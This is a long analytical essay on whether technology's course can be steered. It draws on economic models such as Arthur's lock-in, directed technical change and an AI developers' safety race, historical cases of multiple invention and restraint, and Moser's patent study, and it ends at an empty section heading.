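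Some technologies become less attractive as more people adopt them. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams. If each earlier adopter subtracts 0.1 instead of adding it, people who prefer A switch to B when A gets 20 ahead. The lead can never go far beyond 20 in either direction, and eventually it doesn't depend on which technology was ahead at the start.

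| Effect of each earlier adopter | A's expected long-run share after a head start of 10 |
|---|---|
| Subtracts 0.1 | 50% |
| None | 50% |
| Adds 0.1 | 75% (all of the market in three cases out of four, otherwise none) |

So the same ten adopters can have a permanent effect or none, depending on a feature of the technology that their recruiters may know nothing about.

A large enough improvement to the trailing technology can also undo lock-in. Suppose A is 100 adopters ahead, which gives it a bonus of 10 units over B, and then someone improves B. A buyer chooses B whenever its intrinsic advantage for her, including her own taste, exceeds 0.1 times A's lead. People who prefer B by 2 units return to it once the improvement exceeds 8, and people who prefer A by 2 units switch once it exceeds 12. An improvement of exactly 10 gives each technology a 50% chance, as if A had never been ahead. With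 an improvement of 13, everyone switches to B at once. If A's lead is 1,000, B needs an improvement of 100 rather than 10 to get an even chance.

This is why the timing of policy matters under increasing returns. A half-unit subsidy for B that starts with the first buyer raises B's chance of winning from 50% to 62.5%. Once A is 100 ahead, the same subsidy changes nobody's decision, and the government would have to offer more than 8 units to win back a single buyer. Arthur recommended that a government that clearly prefers one technology tilt the market toward it at the outset. He also warned that using subsidies to keep two such technologies in balance would be precarious, because a small subsidy won't revive the loser and a large one will drive out the winner.

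### A steady tilt against a head start

So far, equal numbers of buyers have preferred each technology. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix to a paper on computer simulation, gives the formula for unequal numbers. If *r* is the ratio of buyers who prefer B to buyers who prefer A, then in the worked example

*P*(*x*) = (1 − *r*^(*x*+20)) / (1 − *r*^40)

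Suppose 55% of arriving buyers prefer A and 45% prefer B. From an even start, A now wins 98% of the time. If B has a head start of ten, A still wins 87% of the time. B would need to start 16 or 17 ahead, nearly at the point of lock-in, to have an even chance.

In the vocabulary of climate science, the head start is an initial condition and the 55–45 split is a forcing. A mild pressure that continues throughout the contest usually beats a sizeable early lead, even under increasing returns, where initial conditions are supposed to matter most. This supports part of Lundblad's argument, since a product launch looks more like a head start and commercial demand more like a tilt. But a law could also create a tilt by making A slightly more attractive to every buyer. With a 55–45 split, the market locks in after about 190 buyers on average, and the law could then lapse without changing the result.

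The model leaves out a good deal. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut prices to win back customers, which is one of the first things an AI company would try. Buyers can't delay their choice to see which technology does better. The bonus from popularity also grows without limit, whereas real improvements may run out. Arthur acknowledged that if improvements run out at a different level for each technology, the two can share the market indefinitely. On the other hand, buyers in the basic model don't look ahead. Arthur found that lock-in can become more severe if they try to guess which technology others will choose, since expecting A to win is a reason to buy A.

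### Why research follows the larger market

In that model, technologies improve because people use them. The theory of directed technical change adds researchers, who decide what to improve by comparing profits. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) applied it to clean and dirty energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. Their model economy has two sectors that make competing inputs, one with clean machines and one with dirty ones. Each researcher picks a sector and, if she succeeds, improves one machine there by a fixed percentage and earns its profits for one period. The next researcher in that sector starts from the improved machine.

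The profitability of clean research relative to dirty research is then the product of four ratios, each comparing clean with dirty:

(chance of success) × (price of the input)^(1/(1−*α*)) × (number of workers) × (quality of existing machines)

Here *α* is the weight of machines, as opposed to labour, in production. The number of workers measures the size of the market, because an improvement to a machine earns more if ten million people use it than if one million do. Existing quality favours the sector already ahead, while price favours the one behind because its product is scarcer. Market size can favour either.

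Which side wins depends on how easily buyers can replace one input with the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written *ε*. If *ε* is 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of dirty energy cuts its relative use by about 3%. When *ε* is above 1 the two inputs are substitutes, and when it is below 1 they are complements, like bread and butter. With substitutes, the sector that is ahead also has the larger market for machines. With complements, the one behind does. After working out prices and employment, and assuming equal chances of success, the relative profitability of clean research comes to roughly

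(clean quality / dirty quality)^((1−*α*)(*ε*−1))

If *α* is 1/3, *ε* is 3 and clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, clean research earns only about 40% as much as dirty research. Researchers therefore work on dirty machines, which get further ahead, and the next year clean research earns even less relative to dirty research. If *ε* is instead 0.5, clean research earns about 26% more than dirty research, and the clean sector catches up without help. These figures leave out a small correction for the current period's research, which makes little difference here.

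If clean and dirty products are substitutes, a government can reverse the spiral by subsidising clean research. At the start, the subsidy would have to add about 150% to the profits from that research. The necessary subsidy falls as clean machines improve, reaching about 15% when they are 90% as good as dirty ones. Soon after clean machines catch up, researchers stay in the clean sector for their own profit. The subsidy can then end, and the shift towards clean technology will continue to grow.

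But the government has to keep up the subsidy until that point. If research improves machines by 2% a year, clean machines take 35 years to go from half as good as dirty ones to equally good. If the government stops after ten years, clean machines are only about 61% as good. Researchers then go back to dirty machines, and ten years later the ratio is back to one half. Dirty machines also improve while the government waits to begin, so if it waits ten years, the subsidy has to last about 45 years instead of 35.

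When two sectors' products are complements, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on where researchers work. If one sector gets ahead, the other's product becomes scarce and expensive, and the high price draws researchers back to it.

Even when clean and dirty energy are substitutes, redirecting research may not prevent the harm. If *ε* is at least 1/(1−*α*), or 1.5 in the example, redirecting research also stops dirty production from growing. If *ε* is between 1 and 1.5, researchers stay in the clean sector, but the growth they cause increases demand for everything, including dirty energy. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that permanent regulation is then necessary. They think energy sources are probably close substitutes, and cite evidence that inventors respond to energy prices.

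Their main version also assumes that progress on dirty machines doesn't help improve clean ones. Donald (2025) relaxed this assumption in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* and found that when knowledge passes between technologies, the one behind can catch up by borrowing, which can prevent lock-in and remove the need for a big push. Such borrowing can make a bad path easier to escape, but it can also shrink the lead that an early push gives a good one.

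### Assistants and replacements

Drago hoped AI that assists workers could get far enough ahead to beat AI that replaces them. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) consider the same two kinds of innovation, but they ask which kinds are worth encouraging for workers' sake. In their framework, this depends on whether an innovation makes labour more productive, how much the affected workers earn, and how much of the income from the goods involved goes to labour.

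Anton Korinek writes in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* that self-driving vehicles could eliminate millions of driving jobs and offer the drivers little in return. An augmented-reality assistant, by contrast, could guide a less skilled worker through a difficult task step by step. To encourage innovation that assists workers, he suggests lower taxes on labour, possibly taxes on technologies that only replace workers, a labour-market assessment for publicly funded research, and a say for workers in which technologies their employers adopt.

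The case for such measures is stronger where the social safety net is weaker. Compensating people who lose out from a new technology is expensive and incomplete, so it may be better to influence which technology arrives. If a government could compensate them at no cost, it could let companies develop whatever produced the most and then share out the proceeds.

Korinek and Stiglitz also find that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first but fall beyond a certain threshold, and it becomes better to redistribute income. Suppose a robot does an hour's work for $15, so no employer will pay a person more than $15 for it. A $5 tax on each hour of robot work raises that ceiling to $20. But if the robot's cost falls to $1, keeping the ceiling at $20 takes a $19 tax, and customers pay twenty times what the work would cost without the tax. It is then cheaper for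 society to let robots do the work and give people part of what the robots produce.

Korinek overstates his case when he insists that the path of technology is chosen rather than predetermined, because he also accepts that machines may eventually do virtually all valuable work for less than it costs to keep a person alive. His case for steering is mostly about the years before that. He says steering would give society time to build institutions such as an income for everyone that rises with the earnings of machines. The push doesn't have to last for that purpose. If assistive AI loses its advantage after ten years, the delay will still have been useful, provided somebody used it to build the institutions. Drago's hope is more demanding, because it requires assistive AI to stay ahead without help.

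### Races between developers

AI developers may try to defeat one another, unlike the buyers and researchers in these models. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The first team to finish gains an enormous advantage, and any team can go faster by skimping on safety.

A simplified version with two teams shows how cautious a leader can be and still win. Each team chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. A team's speed is its ability minus its caution, and the faster team wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. An *e* of 0 means the team doesn't care who wins, while an *e* of 1 means it regards a rival's safe victory as no better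 than a disaster.

Suppose the leader's ability is greater by a gap *g*, and it chooses caution *c*. The follower can win only by keeping its own caution just below *c* − *g*. Winning that way is worth about *c* − *g* to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*c*. It will cut its caution and win if

*c* − *g* > (1 − *e*)*c*, or equivalently *c* > *g*/*e*

The leader's caution can therefore be at most *g*/*e*, capped at 1, if it is to avoid being overtaken. With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity, the limit is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the limit rises to 0.4, and if enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely careful. So a developer that wants to be safe can either get further ahead or make its rivals mind losing less, and the second option doesn't require it to build faster.

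The follower's behaviour also affects the risk, even though it loses. In the earlier case of full enmity and a gap of 0.2, if the follower makes a binding promise to keep its caution at 0.5, the leader can raise its own to almost 0.7 and still win. The chance of disaster then drops from 80% to about 30%. The promise has to be binding because the follower could otherwise break it and overtake a leader that trusted it.

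If there are only two teams and the leader drops out because it cares about safety, the other team has no rival and can take its time. But if a third team is only 0.05 behind the second, the second team can set its caution no higher than 0.05 without losing its lead, and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 95%. A cautious leader with a comfortable lead may therefore do more good by staying in the race, although a leader that simply wanted to win would make the same argument.

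*Racing to the precipice* argues that more teams can make the race more dangerous, because somebody is then more likely to be close behind the leader. Enmity between teams and, more surprisingly, information about the other teams also add to the danger. In the two-team version, rivals with some enmity who learn that they are exactly level take no precautions at all. This complicates proposals for openness between laboratories. Although openness about safety measures makes promises easier to check, laboratories that also disclose their capabilities may all learn how close the race is.

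These results depend on how the race works. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's article *AI race*, the model fits any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can speed up by relaxing their precautions. If several companies can profit, a company loses less by coming second, which has much the same effect as lower enmity. And if customers insist on reliable products, some safety work may help a company win.

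The model also has a single finish line, while AI companies release one generation of systems after another. In a continuing race, a cautious leader can delay the frontier only by the follower's lag, the time the next developer takes to match the leader's capability. If the lag is four months and the leader pauses for twelve, the frontier arrives at most four months late, assuming the follower keeps up its own pace. If the leader later regains its old position, there is no lasting delay. But if the follower has been copying the leader, it will slow down when it has nothing new to copy, and the pause will delay the frontier for longer.

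### Which conditions hold for AI

The surviving share *s* is below 1 when popularity brings no advantage, the two technologies are complements, knowledge flows freely to whoever is behind, or a less careful rival can take the lead. It is above 1 while a lead attracts buyers or researchers who extend that lead. It settles at 1 once the winner has the whole market. It is also 1 for a delay if nobody ever makes up the lost time. A push that would have lasted can still fade if its sponsors stop before the technology can hold its position without their support.

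At least two of the conditions under which an early push fades hold for AI. Several developers compete near the frontier, and knowledge passes between them, as it did when Google published its research on the transformer. This makes it hard for a single company to have a lasting effect on timing or to keep a technical idea to itself. It is weaker evidence that effects on control or use will fade, because a rival's progress doesn't automatically undo what a company or a government has done.

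Several companies now sell similar AI systems, so the race model's central assumption, that the first to finish takes nearly everything, does not describe the present market. The assumption could become true if AI starts to improve itself quickly, as MacAskill expects.

Increasing returns are plausible for AI, since more users can bring more feedback and more tools built around a product, but their strength is uncertain. Whether an early lead lasts depends on how the value of popularity compares with the gap in quality when a rival releases something better. A lead in users could decide which kind of system survives if companies' models stay close in quality, but it won't protect anyone if companies keep overtaking one another by wide margins.

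It is also uncertain how readily employers would swap AI that assists their staff for AI that replaces them. If they treat the two as close substitutes, a temporary subsidy for assistive AI could permanently redirect research toward it, but for the same reason, a modest advantage in price or quality could shift the market toward AI that replaces staff.

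## What the history of technology shows

Economists can use models to work out when an early push would last, but only real cases can show how often those conditions have held. Historians can look for near-reruns of the past, such as two people independently making the same invention or two societies developing without contact. They can also study deliberate attempts to stop or redirect a technology.

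### Inventions with several inventors

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley both discovered oxygen in 1774. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, no matter who makes it, although nobody can know this in advance.

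The list mixes nearly simultaneous discoveries with ones made decades apart. It counts Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in 1865 together with its rediscovery by three botanists in 1900, and it pairs a result in geometry from 1733 with one from 1840. These cases are fair evidence that someone else would eventually have made the discovery, but the gaps were 35 and 107 years, and most people who want to delay a technology would consider even the shorter one a success. Ogburn also admitted that one claimant's version was sometimes more complete than the other's. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, wrote in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge that critics attacked the list for being imprecise about what counts as the same idea.

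The sociologist Robert Merton had found more than 260 examples of multiple discovery by 1961, according to Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* Merton also noticed that scholars had been independently discovering this pattern since the early nineteenth century. He wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are working on the problem. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his bolder hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". On this view, discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need a special explanation.

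According to the historian John Hedley Brooke in the London Review of Books, Merton argued that discoveries made by only one person would have been made by others if the first discoverer hadn't forestalled them. Once Darwin had published, for example, nobody else needed to discover natural selection. Merton cited scientists' strong concern with priority as evidence, since people who hurry to publish first presumably think a rival could beat them.

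This is plausible, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because even a discovery made by only one person counts as a multiple that somebody forestalled. Discoveries that stay hidden are a better test. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left many of his results unpublished, and other scientists later found them again, but one scientist is a small sample.

To measure how common multiples are, researchers must also count the discoveries that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed several attempts in *How common is independent discovery?* Probably the best comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. They normally deposit each structure in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until they publish. Hill and Stein used these deposits to find teams that had worked independently on closely related proteins.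 They found such teams for only 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

Other methods give similar or lower figures. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy doubles this to about 2.5%, assuming that the average project was half finished. The US patent office used to hold formal proceedings when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014, which Clancy compares with roughly 6.3 million successful applications. Even if every case was a genuine coincidence, that is about one patent in 5,000.

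Clancy uses such figures to estimate how long the world would wait if the original discoverer gave up. Suppose the chance that somebody else makes the discovery is a constant *p* each year. The chance that nobody does within twenty years is then (1 − *p*)^20, and the average wait is 1/*p* years.

| Yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery | Chance that nobody does in 20 years | Average wait |
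|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 1,000 years |
| 2.5% | 60% | 40 years |
| 10% | 12% | 10 years |
| 50% | about 0.0001% | 2 years |

These waits are rough estimates, because the yearly chance may rise as related knowledge grows or fall as researchers move to other subjects. It is also lower for projects that take longer than a year.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley seems to contradict all this in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, which found that two or more teams had invented almost every one at about the same time. The findings differ mostly because Lemley's surveys cover significant technologies, while Clancy's sources cover every paper or patent in a field, most of which attract little interest. In structural biology, proteins that scientists had reason to expect would be important drew many more teams, and the busiest cluster of proteins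 had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. Clancy suggests 10% a year as an illustration for an important idea. He concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is robust, but the positions of the branches and twigs are not.

Dafoe's guess that reinforcement learning from human feedback would have arrived two years later without safety researchers corresponds to the bottom row of the table, a 50% chance per year. That is far higher than any rate in these studies, but it isn't absurd for a technique that a growing industry needed.

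Discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most likely to be delayed for a long time, because few people are looking for them. This gives Drago some support, since if hardly anyone foresaw how far language models would go, the people who built the early ones may have been harder to replace than Mechanize's founders assume. But once everyone knows that an approach works, a company that drops out probably delays it very little.

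As with Heilbroner's examples, even a very high rate of simultaneous invention would show only that individual inventors are replaceable, because the same conditions can lead different people to the same invention. Bell and Gray lived in the same country, had both been trying to improve the telegraph, and could sell to the same customers. Lemley himself attributes simultaneous invention to earlier inventions, changes in demand and cheaper materials, which rival inventors usually share.

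### Societies that developed apart

War has sometimes exposed scientists in different countries to different research. After the First World War broke out in 1914, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. In a study that Clancy describes, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. They also compared paper titles and found that the two sides' subjects grew less alike each year until the war ended. The gap then stopped widening but did not close completely.

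The Cold War kept American and Soviet mathematicians apart for much longer. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact improved around 1990, he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that researchers there had done a great deal of work on similar problems. It is less clear how much American mathematics had lost overall, because the number of papers and the citations to them didn't change much after the Soviet collapse.

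These separations were also incomplete. Both sides had started from the same mathematics, and important results may have crossed the border. Where each government badly wanted to match the other, their technologies diverged less. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with some help from spies.

The Americas developed separately from the Old World for thousands of years before 1492. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, argues in *Progression of the Inevitable* that ancient peoples on different continents developed technologies in the same order. For example, people invented writing independently three or four times. This is better evidence of convergence than Bell and Gray's work on the telephone, because a scribe in Mexico shared no literature or market with one in Mesopotamia.

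The wheel is a harder case for Kelly. The textbook chapter *Trade and Technology* notes that societies in Mesoamerica and the Andes did not use wheeled transport before contact with the rest of the world. Archaeologists have found pre-Columbian ceramic toys with wheels in Mexico, so somebody there evidently had the idea too, although Ogburn thought that people had probably invented the wheel only once. *The Myth of the Missing Wheel*, by the blogger mrjwells (2025), repeats the usual explanation that Mesoamericans had no large draft animals and that much of their land was rugged.

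If that is right, a determinist can say that the Mesoamericans had the idea of the wheel but not the conditions that make it useful. This explains the lack of carts better than the lack of wheelbarrows, which need no animal, or of the potter's wheel, which needs neither an animal nor a road. Animals and roads don't guarantee the wheelbarrow either, since Europeans had them, and wheels, for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common in Europe in the later Middle Ages.

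The hourglass took almost as long to appear. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who is building a "tech tree" of more than 1,550 inventions and the links between them, describes the delay in the magazine Asterisk. Water clocks are at least 3,500 years old and glassblowing about 2,000, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans had built fully mechanical clocks. A prerequisite may have been missing, perhaps in how well craftsmen could match and seal the two bulbs, or older hourglasses may have broken. Otherwise, the gap of some 1,300 years counts against the premise in Mechanize's argument that somebody soon makes an invention once the ones it depends on exist. The premise is more likely to hold in a century with millions of paid researchers.

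A determinist could respond that such examples don't matter, because these societies weren't properly technological. Matthijs Maas, in *No True Scotland*, rejects this. Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, considers five ways of deciding which civilisations count:

- They built the things people associate with civilisation, such as pyramids and roads. This is circular if the question is whether all civilisations build the same things.
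- They left great art behind. This favours societies that worked in stone.
- They treated people well. Many inventive societies were brutal.
- They outlasted their rivals. Complex states often fell to neighbours with simpler technology.
- They contributed to the industrial revolution. Historians disagree about whether coal, population, printing or a "culture of improvement" was decisive, so nobody knows which earlier technologies to include.

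The last is the most serious. Heilbroner thought capitalism acted on technical change like a force field, which made the path of technology more predictable in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China. Maas replies that premodern societies innovated too, and that slow change can help a historian because an invention's effects have time to appear before the next one arrives. He recommends considering the evidence from every society and then deciding how much weight each case deserves.

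He is right that nobody should dismiss a case merely because it is old, but how much weight it deserves depends on the claim. Mesoamerica is relevant to whether people soon exploit every useful idea they have. It is a poor test of Dafoe's claim that competition forces people to adopt what their rivals use, because no rival with wheeled carts and horses threatened the Mesoamericans until the Spanish arrived.

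Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* brings together much of the research on this question. He starts from a thought experiment by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again, and expected a radically different result. Clancy thinks the history of technology would differ much less if rerun. He argues that people can probably have a large effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms will tend to appear eventually in one form or another.

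His case for path dependence begins with the number of ways to combine existing components. A thousand components can form about 166 million groups of three, far more than anyone could try. Inventors try them haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead, often by luck, then attracts more work, much as in Arthur's model. The case against path dependence is that most combinations may be useless, that the laws of nature are the same for everyone and can be discovered by many routes, and that inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead.

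Clancy only suspects that the major paradigms would "eventually" reappear, and he gives no date, which was also the problem with Mechanize's prediction. The larger difficulty for AI is deciding what counts as a paradigm. Machines that learn from data probably do, and the personality of a particular chatbot surely doesn't. Barnett and colleagues would count full automation as a major paradigm that would reappear, while Drago would count it as something people could choose not to pursue. Clancy's synthesis can't settle that disagreement, and it covers who controls a technology in less depth than when it arrives and what form it takes.

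### Attempts to stop, delay or redirect a technology

Deliberate attempts to steer technology are more direct evidence of whether people can do it. Mechanize's argument makes exceptions for technologies that have good substitutes or slow benefits, so in each case it matters what the alternative was and how much people gave up.

Firearms in Japan are the most famous example. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. In the popular account, told in Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the Tokugawa shoguns restricted gunmaking after unifying the country, and the samurai went back to the sword for more than two centuries. Historians have since disputed much of this. David Howell, for example, showed that villagers kept many guns to protect their crops from wild animals, and the lords still had guns in their armouries. So the shoguns regulated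 firearms rather than abolishing them, and much of the decline came from peace. With few wars to fight, Japan gave up little by relying on swords. That changed when American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan rearmed within a generation. The shoguns were able to control who made guns and what people used them for over some 250 years because they had already beaten their rivals.

Nuclear power stalled in the United States without a national ban. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactor orders, many before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Campaigners, regulators, rising costs, high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity all contributed, and it is hard to say how much each mattered. The slump lasted more than thirty years, and the first reactor begun after it, one of two new units in Georgia, entered service in 2023. Coal and gas were ready substitutes,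 so the loss in electricity was modest, though Americans breathed dirtier air. France, which had little coal or gas of its own, kept building reactors and came to get about 70% of its electricity from them. The United States also kept nuclear power in its Navy's submarines, where it had no substitute, since no other engine lets a submarine stay under water for months.

Human cloning became a realistic prospect in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. President Clinton barred federal funding for it within weeks, and many countries later made it a crime to create a cloned baby, though the United States never passed a federal ban. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. The restraint has been nearly universal, but few people badly wanted human cloning. Infertile couples could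 use IVF and donated eggs or sperm, and researchers who wanted matching stem cells learned to make them from adult cells, so little was lost by giving it up. The danger to the child was also obvious, as Dolly was the only success among 277 attempts.

The US government failed to stop the spread of strong encryption. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only weakened versions, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for students with borrowed computers to crack. The government largely gave up the controls in 2000. By then foreign programmers had supplied substitutes, and unlike the advanced chips that governments now restrict, a program can cross a border as text. Volunteers in Europe scanned one from a printed book. Strong encryption was also commercially valuable, because online shops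 and banks needed security that customers could trust. But the weak design that engineers had adopted to comply with the controls remained in use, though nobody wanted it to. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

Solar power is the clearest case of redirection. The United States and Japan paid for research after the oil crisis of 1973, Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and a German law of 2000 guaranteed panel owners a fixed price for their electricity for twenty years. Chinese manufacturers, with support from their own government, then built factories big enough to supply the world. Fossil fuels were cheaper for decades, so the sponsors gave up money by backing solar. In Germany, that money came from a surcharge on electricity bills until 2022. Panel prices have fallen by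 roughly 20% each time total production doubled. At that rate, a tenfold fall in price takes just over ten doublings, which multiply total production by about 1,300. Few private buyers would have paid for that growth when panels were expensive. Solar now competes without subsidy in many places. Demand from satellites and remote equipment would have kept a small industry alive without this support, so governments probably brought cheap solar power forward by an unknown number of years rather than creating it.

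Japan under the Tokugawa had no serious rival, nuclear power had substitutes, and cloning offered little advantage. When the advantage was large and others could supply it, as with encryption, the restriction failed within a decade. These cases fit Mechanize's narrower claim, but solar power fits it less well, as Drago pointed out. The acts also affected different parts of the trajectory. The Tokugawa mainly affected control, American utilities affected timing, and bans on cloning affected use, since scientists could still clone animals and cells. But these are five well-known cases, and writers on both sides of the debate chose several of them to support an argument.

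### Paths not taken

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas surveyed technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He explained in a forum comment that his working list had about 160 candidates, many of which needed further analysis.

Some technologies were delayed without anyone intending it. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have been delayed by decades because early funding and hardware favoured programs that followed explicit rules. Electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, lost it, and came back a century later. Maas attributes the loss partly to buyers seeing petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring.

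Such delays show that the timing of a technology can vary, but they aren't examples of steering, because nobody was trying to hold the technology back. Cases of deliberate restraint are more useful. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust". A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Treaties ended American efforts to use the weather as a weapon.

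The sponsors of several of these probably lost little by giving them up. A military that already has hydrogen bombs gains hardly anything from one too big to use. Nuclear weapons programmes are a better test, because it is hard to think of a greater military advantage. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 such programmes, and by Maas's count they abandoned most of them, even though some of those states had hostile neighbours.

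Barnett and colleagues could answer that many of these states had a substitute in the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. That is true of South Korea but less obviously of South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them, though by then its government felt less threatened and expected to lose power. In any case, this restraint limited how many governments control nuclear weapons, but it came after the first few states had built them and didn't remove the weapons.

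In Maas's reading, states and companies found it easier to hold back from a technology when it needed long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, when a single institution owned the work, or when the public disliked it. He considered these features absent or weaker in AI, and he doesn't claim that AI will be easy to restrain. He was writing in August 2022, before ChatGPT. The first two features now look weaker still, because AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year from intermediate products and several of them are near the frontier. Public aversion may have grown.

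The survey's list of 160 candidates also isn't enough to work out how often restraint succeeds. That would require knowing how many technologies people tried and failed to restrain, and how many they could have built but never seriously considered. The list of 148 multiples has a similar limitation, since it doesn't show how often inventors independently arrive at the same thing.

Both numbers are hard to get because abandoned technologies leave so little evidence. Maas illustrates this with an example from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were at least 400 feet tall, far taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire, and they eventually burned down completely, which is one reason most people have heard of the Colosseum but not of them. A weapon that was only ever proposed in a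 memo leaves even less evidence than the towers did.

Failed bans are much easier to remember than cancelled projects, because when arms control breaks down there are missiles to photograph and often victims to mourn. Even historians who find a cancelled project in a footnote may misread it, as Maas wrote on Verfassungsblog, by assuming that the technology could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Sometimes they are right, but in other cases officials were worried about risks, treaties or public opinion, and a few projects ended because of quarrels between departments.

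This bias could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 100 attempts at restraint succeed, and that historians notice 90% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. They will know of 45 failures and 10 successes, and will conclude that restraint works about 18% of the time instead of 50%. Secrecy can bias the count in the other direction. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, so for years outsiders could have counted the treaty as a success. A researcher who sets out to find restraint may also mistake ordinary commercial failure for it.

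A fairer sample would start with proposals instead of outcomes. For example, a historian could trace what became of every weapon that engineers pitched to a defence ministry in 1955, including those now forgotten.

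## Statistical studies of policies that redirect innovation

Historians tend to choose famous cases. Economists can avoid some of this problem by collecting every patent or product in a field and comparing inventors who faced a policy with inventors who didn't. They need the comparison because research changes direction for many reasons. Car makers who do more work on electric motors after a rise in fuel tax might have done so anyway, and the best check is to compare them with car makers who faced a smaller rise in the same years.

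### Patent laws and the choice of industry

Researchers can't use patent records to measure invention in a country without patents, so Petra Moser's *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2005) uses the catalogues of two world's fairs, held in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. National committees chose exhibits for novelty and usefulness, whether or not they were patented. Moser, an economic historian, sorted nearly 15,000 exhibits by industry. They came from 12 countries in 1851 and 10 in 1876. She classed Switzerland and Denmark as having no patent law in 1851, and Switzerland and the Netherlands as having none in 1876.

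She hypothesized that inventors who can't get a patent will work on things they can keep secret. A rival can copy a reaping machine by looking at it, but twelve experts at the London fair failed to reconstruct a Swiss inventor's watch springs. British exhibitors had patented nearly 40% of their manufacturing machines and fewer than 10% of their scientific instruments, a category that included watches.

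The countries without patent laws concentrated on instruments. In Moser's 2003 working paper, which adjusts for population and income, instruments made up about 28% of their exhibits in 1851, against 8% for other countries. By 1876 the shares were 19% and 6%, so the gap had narrowed from 20 points to 13, although Switzerland still had no patent law. Moser tentatively suggests that domestic law mattered less once inventors could patent more easily abroad.

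She found no evidence that patent laws increased the total amount of innovation. Switzerland sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants to London, more than any country except Belgium. Donges and Selgert (2021) reached a different result for nineteenth-century Germany, where patent laws differed between states until 1877. They found more exhibits after the adoption of Prussia's patent law, which they attribute to the competition and free spread of knowledge that the law encouraged.

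The main weakness of Moser's study is that its thousands of exhibits come from very few countries. Only three small countries lacked patent laws, and one of them, Switzerland, might have made watches under any law. Her best evidence against this objection comes from the Netherlands, which abolished patents in 1869 for political reasons. Food processing rose from 11% of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to 36% in 1876, as Dutch firms took up products such as margarine, whose makers could keep their recipes secret.

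But food's share also grew in countries with patent laws, from about 4% to nearly 16% in Moser's estimates. Whether the Dutch shift looks unusual depends on the measure. The Dutch share rose twice as much in percentage points (25 against 12), but it only tripled, while the share in countries with patents roughly quadrupled.

A comparison between countries also can't rule out the possibility that patent laws changed where people invented things more than what was invented worldwide. If Swiss inventors turned to instruments while British inventors turned to machines, each country's mix of inventions would change, but the world's mix might not.

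### Fuel prices and car patents

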